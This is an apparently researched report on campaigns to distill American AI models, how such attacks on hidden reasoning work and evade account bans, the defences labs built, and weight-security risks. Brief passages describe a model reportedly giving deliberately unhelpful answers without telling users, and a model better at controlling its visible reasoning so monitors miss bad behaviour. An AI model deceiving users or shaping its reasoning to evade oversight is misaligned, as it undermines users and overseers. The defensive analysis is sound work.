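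Individual requests often looked ordinary, but according to Anthropic, the campaigns were recognizable because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which would be unlikely if the requests came from thousands of unrelated customers.

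Anthropic is in a good position to know that these requests happened, because they reached its own systems. It is harder to identify the companies behind them. Anthropic says it did so with high confidence, and that other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their platforms. But it describes the kinds of records it used without publishing them, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust. It is harder still to show what the laboratories did with the answers. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic watched the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it later released. The evidence doesn't show how much any of the resulting models improved.

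The number of accusations has grown. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed seven campaigns to laboratories based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an episode from the September report, in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If these came from Moonshot's own customers, they would have been especially useful prompts, since a company wants its model to do well on what its customers ask.

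### OpenAI's more cautious accusation

OpenAI also disclosed a campaign to copy its models' capabilities on 30 September. The campaign began on 1 July with a few requests and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it stopped all of it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

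Sixteen thousand requests is a thousandth of the volume Anthropic reported in February. Even if the campaign succeeded, it would have produced a fairly small dataset, though possibly a valuable one. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and didn't say which models they targeted.

OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, which is weaker than saying Moonshot ordered it. OpenAI did not know whether everyone involved belonged to a single group, and it didn't say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot.

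By November, OpenAI was reporting action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Either many people are trying or a few are opening many accounts, but the figures don't measure how much anyone has copied.

### A resemblance in Kimi K3

Researchers outside the companies looked for signs of copying in the finished models. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports on work by a group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations. The group obtained some hidden reasoning traces from closed models, then gave open-weight models the first few words of these traces to see how they would continue.

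On certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote continuations very similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling, an American open-weight model, and a model from DeepSeek didn't resemble Claude in this way, so not all reasoning models share the similarity.

The researchers nonetheless warned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Similar training methods might produce similar habits of reasoning, or Moonshot could have trained on a dataset someone else had collected, perhaps without knowing where all of it came from. The evidence is still useful because it comes from the model itself and doesn't depend on company records that nobody else can check.

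### What the American agencies allege

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, made the broadest accusation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

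The agencies may well have intelligence that the companies lack. But their advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly list models and skills. These details make the accusation more specific but no easier to check, because the entries lack the kind of evidence that Anthropic described for its three cases.

The advisory's list of models DeepSeek allegedly copied from can't accurately describe how DeepSeek trained the original R1. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several periods.

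Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights. Moonshot could have downloaded that model and collected its answers without using an OpenAI account, so including it adds little to a case about fraudulent access.

### Chinese developers in their own words

Attribution is less of a problem with the Reuters investigation, because many of the documents its reporters reviewed openly describe using American models to create training data. They reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

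In an April 2025 paper cited by The Straits Times, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide programming problems, then training a smaller model to do the planning. Reuters also found Chinese companies developing software to automate this sort of work.

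These documents are good evidence that distillation from American models has become routine in China. They are much weaker evidence for the allegations about secret campaigns, because publishing a paper about using GPT-4o is very different from running thousands of fake accounts. Chinese government documents encourage companies to use distillation in manufacturing and elsewhere, but Reuters found none that told them to distill American models.

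### The replies

In July, Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to create Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Shepard reports that none of the six companies in the advisory immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. In his quoted reply, he disputed America's motives but did not discuss the accounts or the requests.

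Chinese officials had answered more substantively in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times. It said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

They have a point about the technique. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry standard and says that using closed models for it has always been a grey area. Ai2 trained Olmo on outputs from both open and closed models, and Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese ones. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk, under questioning in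 his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

Distillation alone is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, though none of this excuses opening accounts under false names. Whether a company broke the rules depends on whose outputs it used, how it got them and what it had agreed to.

### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

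The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which has an incentive to stress the problem, said in February that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on copied capabilities.

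The agencies base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows the companies wanted the data very much, but not how much it helped them. If the "billions of tokens" came to 20 billion across all six companies, that would be 1% of the 2 trillion tokens Google used to train the small Gemma-2-2B, and pretraining a large model takes far more.

Copied answers are therefore unlikely to have replaced pretraining. They could still save much of the compute used in later stages of training, as Redwood Research argued about developers copying their own models. If a company does its own pretraining but takes many of its reasoning and coding examples from Claude, it could honestly call its work mostly original even though an American official could also honestly say that copying closed much of the gap.

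The reported volumes may also be too low. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against keeping their products easy to use. If the companies miss many campaigns, the actual volume could be several times larger.

Training the same model with and without the copied answers, then comparing the results, would settle the dispute. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish what they find. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence better supports calling copying "one important factor" in these companies' work as a whole than "the core" of it.

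### Has anyone copied a restricted skill?

All the known campaigns seem to have targeted skills with a large ordinary market. Anthropic lists reasoning, tool use and coding as the main targets. For DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, the US agencies list skills including legal work, customer service, mathematics and software engineering, but not exploit writing or virology. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese models able to match the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 would help state-backed hackers, but it presents this as a future possibility.

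The closest case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, so the data would have come from a model that could write exploits very well.

Moonshot probably didn't get many exploits from Fable. Blocked requests for exploits went to the weaker Opus 4.8, so anyone who collected the answers would mostly have been copying Opus 4.8. Moonshot also had little time. Fable was available for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and by the end of July Moonshot had already denied that K3 came from distillation. Unless Moonshot had some other access to Fable, it could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training.

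K3 could still have gained some attacking skill as a by-product of learning Fable's approach to code, a possibility OpenAI raised. K3's weights are open, so anyone can test how well it writes exploits. But a high score would not show whether that skill came from Fable, another model or Moonshot's own training.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Someone who copied a dangerous capability for criminal use would not announce it, and a developer that catches someone copying sees the requests but not the model trained on the answers.

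The restricted versions are harder targets because they have far fewer users, all of whom have to pass identity checks. But a copier who got in might not need many answers. The Shanghai researchers built their dataset from about 5,000 answers. An organisation with Anthropic's Red Team Access can have 75 users, who could collect that many in about three months if each saved one every working day. Nobody has published how many examples it takes to teach a good programming model to write exploits reliably. If it takes thousands, a dishonest partner could collect them without using the model more than an honest one would.

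## How well do defences against copying work?

By their own measurements, Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder to collect their models' hidden reasoning. No outsider appears to have audited the figures, which don't cover ordinary answers or copiers who have switched to another company's models. Copying is probably much harder than in mid-2026 for someone who needs millions of reasoning traces, but it may be hardly any harder for someone who needs a few thousand ordinary answers.

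### Who may open an account

The most direct defence is to keep copiers from getting accounts. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* names programmes for education, security research and start-ups as weak entry points. Stricter checks in these programmes mostly burden students, researchers and small companies. Security research is the most awkward case because companies want security researchers in their trusted-partner programmes.

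Checks make accounts more expensive for copiers but still affordable. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so copiers must be able to replace them fairly cheaply. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A ban on such an account costs the copier a subscription fee.

Resellers weaken the checks further. Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud provider or an aggregator, a service that offers models from several developers. The agencies say that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. They also describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that gets around the American companies' regional restrictions. The developer may then see thousands of users as one large customer, and can't easily tell which of them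 are collecting training data.

A November 2026 rule requires platforms that resell access to OpenAI's models to get the company's approval. OpenAI can therefore require resellers to know who their customers are, and cut off those that don't. The rule burdens small, honest platforms and their users, and is unlikely to deter the transfer stations, which were already breaking the terms of use.

Approved resellers also need technical protections as good as the developer's own. Tom's Hardware reports that at the end of September, OpenAI still had to bring models hosted by its partners up to the same standard. Until it did, a copier blocked on OpenAI's own service had a reason to try a partner's.

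### What a user may see

A model often needs its hidden reasoning again later in the conversation. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude, returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer's program stores the block, which it can't read, and sends it back with the next message.

Independent researchers showed in July 2026 that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The companies then blocked the reported attacks.

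Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains one of the new protections. When a block is sent back, the API checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same as when Claude produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. On several recent models, including Mythos 5.2, only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it.

This causes trouble for honest developers whose programs edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation and save money, or to add a tool halfway through a task. A developer can rewrite the program to use Anthropic's own functions for these edits, or let the API discard the affected reasoning, which can considerably increase the number of tokens Claude uses. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created from 31 August, where it saw the most abuse, and later to every API account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

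The account restriction also protects customers. Reasoning can contain private information, and if the hospital's security team accidentally shares a transcript, outsiders can't use their own accounts to recover the contents of the encrypted blocks.

OpenAI has introduced similar limits with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and runs classifiers on both requests and answers.

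None of these defences hides the answers. Customers have to be able to read the code they pay for, and a copier can train a model on that code. In OpenAI's transfer study, the student model trained only on visible material did better on cyber tests at lower compute budgets.

### Finding one campaign in thousands of accounts

A request meant to help copy a model can be identical to a legitimate one. The Frontier Model Forum lists common copying methods, such as asking a model to criticise a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer, and notes that each also has harmless uses. A mathematics teacher, for example, might ask for either.

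Counting requests per account doesn't help much. In the July campaign against OpenAI, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, an average of about four each. Anthropic accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign, which Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) puts at 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. That is about 1,150 per account, which an ordinary business could easily send.

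Developers therefore look for connections between accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists payment methods and the timing of prompts as signs of a campaign, along with the repeated, similarly worded prompts that Anthropic described in February. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts this way. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bans often came within two hours of a campaign's start, while KultureGeek says they "sometimes" did.

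Two hours is fast for an investigation, but a large network can send many requests in that time. If every account in a network of 20,000, like the one Anthropic described in February, sent one request a minute, the network would send 2.4 million requests in two hours. The bans are much more effective against a network that has to work slowly to avoid attention.

Some honest customers will look like part of a campaign. They may share a payment provider with fraudulent accounts, or use the same prompt as thousands of others. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700, or about 3%. That could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that appeals rarely succeed even when a ban is wrong. The figure excludes innocent people who never appealed.

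Anthropic's classifiers block requests that try to extract reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of requests and are roughly as robust as its bioweapons safeguards. At 0.1%, a software company that sends 50,000 legitimate requests a day would have about 50 wrongly blocked. In practice, most customers probably have none wrongly blocked, while people who study how models reason probably have many.

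Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. This makes repeated probing more expensive for copiers, but customers whose requests are wrongly blocked may also have to pay.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the defences also cost the company significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. That traffic is far larger than the "billions of tokens" the US agencies say Chinese companies extracted. The two figures may not be comparable, because traffic includes what customers send, and some of it may have come from resellers' ordinary customers.

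### Making the answers worse teachers

A developer could also give copiers answers that are less useful for training. Techzine claims that Fable 5 does a crude version of this. When it detects a distillation attempt, it reportedly hides its reasoning and gives deliberately unhelpful answers, without telling the user. If so, a customer flagged by mistake is worse off than one who gets an error message, because they may unknowingly rely on a bad answer.

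*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a subtler method, which makes the teacher favour words in its reasoning that would harm a student trained on them. The developer uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student, then makes a copy of it and slightly adjusts the copy's weights to make it worse at some task, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy assigns a word a higher probability than the original stand-in does, training on that word would probably harm the student.

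For each possible next word w, the developer calculates a harm score H(w), which is the worsened copy's log probability for the word minus the original's, divided by the size of the nudge. The new probability is then proportional to:

T(w) × exp[λ × H(w)]

Here T(w) is the teacher's ordinary probability, and λ sets how strongly the developer favours harmful words. With λ = 0 nothing changes. In this invented example, the teacher is choosing between three ways to continue a calculation:

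| Next step | Harm score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Correct but roundabout | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Confusing | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

At λ = 1 the teacher would choose the confusing step about a third of the time, so the honest user would also get worse reasoning. The method is useful only if some setting harms the student much more than the teacher. Savani and colleagues found such settings on mathematics problems, where students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than students trained on ordinary samples from a teacher of similar accuracy.

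*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the defence into the teacher by retraining only its last layer, so that its answers stay good but mislead students trained on them. The researchers reported that these students did far worse, while the teacher performed about as well as before.

Older work on image classifiers is a reason for caution. In *Undistillable* (2021), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained "nasty teachers", which classified images about as accurately as normal models but gave misleading probabilities to the wrong answers. This defence worked against students trained in the standard way. A year later, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues showed in *Distilling the Undistillable* that students could learn much more from these teachers with a modified training method, which a copier would be free to use.

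Someone copying a language model has similar freedom. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers had another model translate them. Any such rewriting would probably destroy much of a pattern that depends on exact word choices. The US agencies also say that Chinese companies have systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, partly to detect countermeasures. If a developer already hides its model's reasoning, it can alter only the final answers, where customers would notice confusing steps most.

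The method also seems poorly suited to exploit-writing tasks. A partner who asks for an exploit needs one that works, and a working exploit is a good training example however oddly the model wrote it.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that "early evidence" suggests a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters specifies that this data is measured by the number of reasoning tokens they extract. OpenAI instead measured how often automated attackers, which adapted when they failed, recovered its models' reasoning, and reported the average success rate across six attacking models.

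| What the company measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: recovery of reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: recovery of reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic: reasoning tokens extracted by distillers | Not given | 1–10% of the earlier amount |

OpenAI's "before" column is for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and its "after" column is for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The model and the safeguards both changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, which could help to separate the two effects.

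A copier would choose whichever attack worked better, so the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% that news headlines mostly used overstates the improvement. Suppose the rates apply to each attempt, and the copier wants 5,000 traces, about as many answers as the Shanghai researchers selected. Using the better attack against each model, the copier would have needed about 9,300 attempts on the original GPT-6 Astra and would need about 560,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra, where the better attack succeeds 0.9% of the time. That is 60 times as many, compared with 270 times if calculated from the headline figures.

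The account defences help here because half a million attempts would be hard to hide. But MiniMax's campaign against Claude had more than 13 million exchanges. If nobody stopped it, a campaign of that size would still yield about 117,000 traces at a success rate of 0.9%.

These tests cover only the attackers OpenAI thought to build. A human team with several months and a commercial motive might find a better attack. Anthropic's figure comes from real copiers, but it includes only the copying Anthropic knows about.

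### Copying that the figures miss

Suppose copiers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a month in ways Anthropic could detect, and 20 million in ways it couldn't. New defences reduce the 100 million to 1 million but don't affect the 20 million. Anthropic would measure a 99% cut, but the true cut would be from 120 million to 21 million, or 82.5%. If some copiers also switched to undetected methods and extracted another 30 million that way, the true cut would be only 57.5%. These numbers are invented. Nobody outside Anthropic can supply the real ones, and Anthropic may not be able to either.

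A copier can also get around defences by buying logs of real people's conversations with a model, perhaps from an app that recorded them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks are fairly simple to stop but this route is much harder to close. Account checks and pattern detection find nothing wrong, because the prompts came from honest customers. Tying encrypted reasoning to the account that generated it does help, because the buyer gets the visible answers but can't use another account to recover the reasoning.

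The defences also came too late to protect anything already collected. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. This allegation concerns a dual-use skill more directly than those about coding and general reasoning. According to The Tribune's account of Anthropic's post, a US testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. That finding doesn't establish where the model got its skills. But if Anthropic is right, a 99% cut in October has no effect on that model, which anyone can download.

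Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold up against new techniques, according to Clubic.

### Did the copiers just move to OpenAI?

In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its anonymous sources said that the two companies had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic's defences were tighter than OpenAI's. IBTimes UK, which summarised the report, points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support it. When IBTimes UK published its summary, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed the allegations about Astra.

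OpenAI's later disclosures make parts of the story more plausible. Automated attackers recovered GPT-6 Astra's reasoning 54% of the time with its original safeguards, so it would have been an attractive target. OKdiario reports that in November OpenAI attributed some extraction attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. This is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that Astra's outputs were used to train either of the named models.

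The claim that Anthropic's defences caused the move has less support. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity OpenAI saw to early July, about two months before Anthropic began restricting new accounts. The US agencies say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. So the copiers may have been using both companies' models all along and relied more on OpenAI's after Anthropic restricted accounts.

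The total amount copied matters more to the outside world than either company's share. If copiers can replace Claude's reasoning with Astra's, a 99% cut at Anthropic might barely reduce what they learn. OpenAI has since strengthened its protections, but the agencies' list of targets also includes Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares technical signs of these campaigns with other providers. Such sharing seems more promising than each company improving its defences alone, although competitors have reason to be careful about what they tell each other.

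Displacement is less of a problem for a restricted capability, because a copier turned away from one model has few others to copy. Many models are good at ordinary coding, but only a few can write exploits as well as Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, and the developers of those models give access only to approved users.

### Are trusted partners easier to watch?

Large-scale copying should be much easier to detect when the group of users is small and vetted. A copier can't open 20,000 partner accounts, and replacing a lost one takes weeks and requires a convincing organisation.

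Most methods for finding copying campaigns depend on volume and repetition, and a dishonest partner may not need either. Even a burst of similar requests might be legitimate, since testing firms run the same attack against many clients.

The content of the requests may be a better guide. The hospital's security team should be asking about patient records software, medical devices and its own network. If it starts requesting exploits for phones, browsers and industrial controllers, the company has good reason to ask why. Someone copying the model would want that variety, because a student model trained on one kind of software would learn a narrow skill. This check works less well for a large testing firm, whose clients may use all of these systems.

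Hiding the reasoning protects against copying by partners as well as strangers, but honest partners lose the most from it. If Mythos writes an exploit that fails, the hospital's testers would like to know which assumptions it made and what else it considered. They can't read the encrypted reasoning in their own transcripts, so they have to work from the visible answer or ask again.

They also lose a way of checking on the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model's reasoning can reveal that it is planning something unauthorised, and that OpenAI thinks it may be a richer signal than actions and final answers alone. If the reasoning is hidden, a partner letting a model run attacks on a copy of its network has to rely on the developer to notice such plans. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because OpenAI also found that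 Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which makes some bad behaviour harder to detect even for those who can read it.

A developer could show full reasoning only to its most trusted partners. That would help the hospital find out why its exploit failed, but it would also give any dishonest partner the training data these defences are meant to protect. It might be safer for the developer to run its own monitor on the hidden reasoning and alert the partner when the model seems to be planning something outside the agreed test.

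## What does an attacker gain when access controls fail?

An attacker gains most by stealing the central model's weights, because they contain every restricted skill and nobody can take them back. A stolen partner account only lets the attacker use a restricted version until the developer notices. Removing a skill from the public version limits the damage when that version's safeguards fail, but it doesn't help when a partner fails to protect its access to a restricted version. In the best-known case, a small group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and there is no sign that they obtained its weights.

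### Five failures compared

The middle column below describes one model behind two sets of safeguards, like Fable and Mythos. The right-hand column describes two models, a public one with the dangerous skill removed and one for partners that keeps it.

| What goes wrong | Same model, different safeguards | Skill removed from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypasses the public version's safeguards | Some or all of the restricted skill, until the developer blocks the bypass | Little beyond the public version's ordinary skills, if the removal worked |
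| A criminal steals a partner's account | The restricted skill, until the developer closes the account | About the same |
| A partner's employee is dishonest | The restricted skill, probably for longer | About the same |
| A thief copies a derived model's weights | Every restricted skill, permanently, because both versions share the weights | From the public version, a model he has to retrain; from a restricted version, its skills, permanently |
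| A thief copies the central model's weights | Every skill, permanently | Every skill, permanently |

If the shared model is the central model, the last two rows of the middle column describe the same theft. The right-hand column holds only if removal works, and Shah and colleagues called removal technically elusive in 2025.

Suppose the developer has removed the ability to write exploits from the public version, and a criminal takes over an account at the firm that tests the hospital's systems. The removal doesn't stop him, because the firm's account reaches the restricted version, which can still write exploits. But if he collects 20 working exploits a day and the developer closes the account after three days, he keeps 60 exploits and can't use the model to write new ones when the hospital changes its software.

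The developer may also have a record of what the attacker requested, which would let it warn the makers of the affected software. The exploits then lose value as people install the patches, but medical devices that nobody can patch stay exposed. If the firm has an exemption from data retention, the developer may not be able to reconstruct those requests.

An attacker could gain slightly more from a shared model, because it also has virology skills and the attacker can try to get past the safeguards that still block them. A restricted version made only for security work might not have those skills.

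Identity checks and hardware keys don't stop a dishonest employee from reaching the same model, because he is authorized to use it. He may also be able to read about the vulnerabilities his employer has already found, and any that remain unfixed are useful to an attacker even without the model. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May.

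An attacker who steals the **weights of a public version that lacks the skill of writing exploits** gets a good programming assistant. If the removal worked, the model can't write exploits even without its safeguards, so the attacker has to teach it. In the best small experiments, restoring a removed skill took nearly as much training as teaching it to a model that had never had it.

That would protect virology better than exploit writing, because a model can practise exploit writing without a teacher. The thief can also take as long as he likes and try retraining methods that nobody had invented when the developer ran its relearning test. The developer can't see his attempts or stop them. A test that is good enough for a hosted public version may therefore be too weak for a version whose weights might leak.

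An attacker who stole Fable's weights would not need to teach a model himself, since Mythos has the same weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which at that rate would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for older models, but they show why someone would rather steal a model than train one.

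### Why the central model concentrates the risk

An attacker gains more by stealing the central model than by stealing a version distilled from it, because the central model has to keep every capability that the other versions lack. Suppose a developer restricts exploit writing, virology and nuclear physics, and makes a separate partner version for each. A thief who copies the central model gets all three skills instead of the one in a partner version, plus any general ability that the smaller versions lost. The developer can't delete the central model after making the other versions because the next versions will be distilled from it.

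One second-hand account suggests how useful such a model could be to an attacker. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the general who leads the NSA said in a private briefing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. Online posts misreported the test as a real breach, and the NSA has made no official statement. If the account is roughly right, an attacker with such a model could break into a hospital network quickly.

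One security advantage of making separate models is that the central model can stay off the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A central model used only for writing training data and internal research doesn't need to serve customers. The weights behind Fable and Mythos have to be on machines that handle public requests. A developer loses this advantage if it gives partners the central model itself as their restricted version.

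*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, but only about 14 hours to copy a 50-gigabyte distilled model. A limit that protects the central model may therefore do little to protect a small restricted version. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and get in the way of legitimate work.

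Besides the weights, a model's outputs and training methods are also worth protecting. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs as critical assets because someone could use them for distillation, and a developer that distills its own models may have a large store of them. Training methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some can leak in a brief conversation, whereas an employee can't memorise terabytes of weights.

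### More partners, more places to attack

Each extra version gives the developer another set of weights to store, and each partner brings its own accounts, staff and suppliers. If every partner has the same chance p of a compromise in a given year, and the compromises are independent, the chance that at least one of n partners has one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each partner independently had a 1% chance of an access control failure, an invented figure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 11% with 12 partners and 87% with 200. Project Glasswing grew from about 12 partners to about 200 between its launch and late May.

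Partners share software and suppliers, so their failures are correlated. This lowers the chance that at least one partner fails in a given year, but one failure can expose several partners at once.

Each extra copy of a restricted version adds a lot of risk, while an extra copy of the public version adds little if the developer has really removed the dangerous skill from it. RAND warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, however well the developer guards the others.

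### How secure are the weights?

RAND's report defines five security levels for model weights. AI companies and researchers now use these levels as a common scale. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, not on staff laptops |
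| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output speed built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues, part of a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their March 2026 draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. So a central model is probably not safe today from a powerful state that badly wants it.

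Companies say more about their planned protections than their current ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies companies had published by that December. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. Microsoft wanted to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and insiders. Both goals are close to SL3.

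Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This seems low, because RAND doesn't count insiders among the threats at SL2 and puts cybercrime syndicates at SL3. A ransomware gang would want a model with strong hacking skills. Google may protect its weights better than it recommends.

OpenAI listed security practices for models at its High level but did not tie them to RAND's scale. It expected to update its framework before it had a model at the Critical level. It has since placed GPT-6 Cyber at that level.

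As of early December 2026, none of these companies seems to have published an independent finding that it meets a particular RAND level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave her own estimate because the information was not public.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing warns about state hackers, people hired under false identities and employees pressured to share secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warnings show what Anthropic worries about but not how well it is protected.

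### What has happened so far

The clearest reported case involves Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, says that members of a private Discord channel got access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group had used it continuously since its release and still had access.

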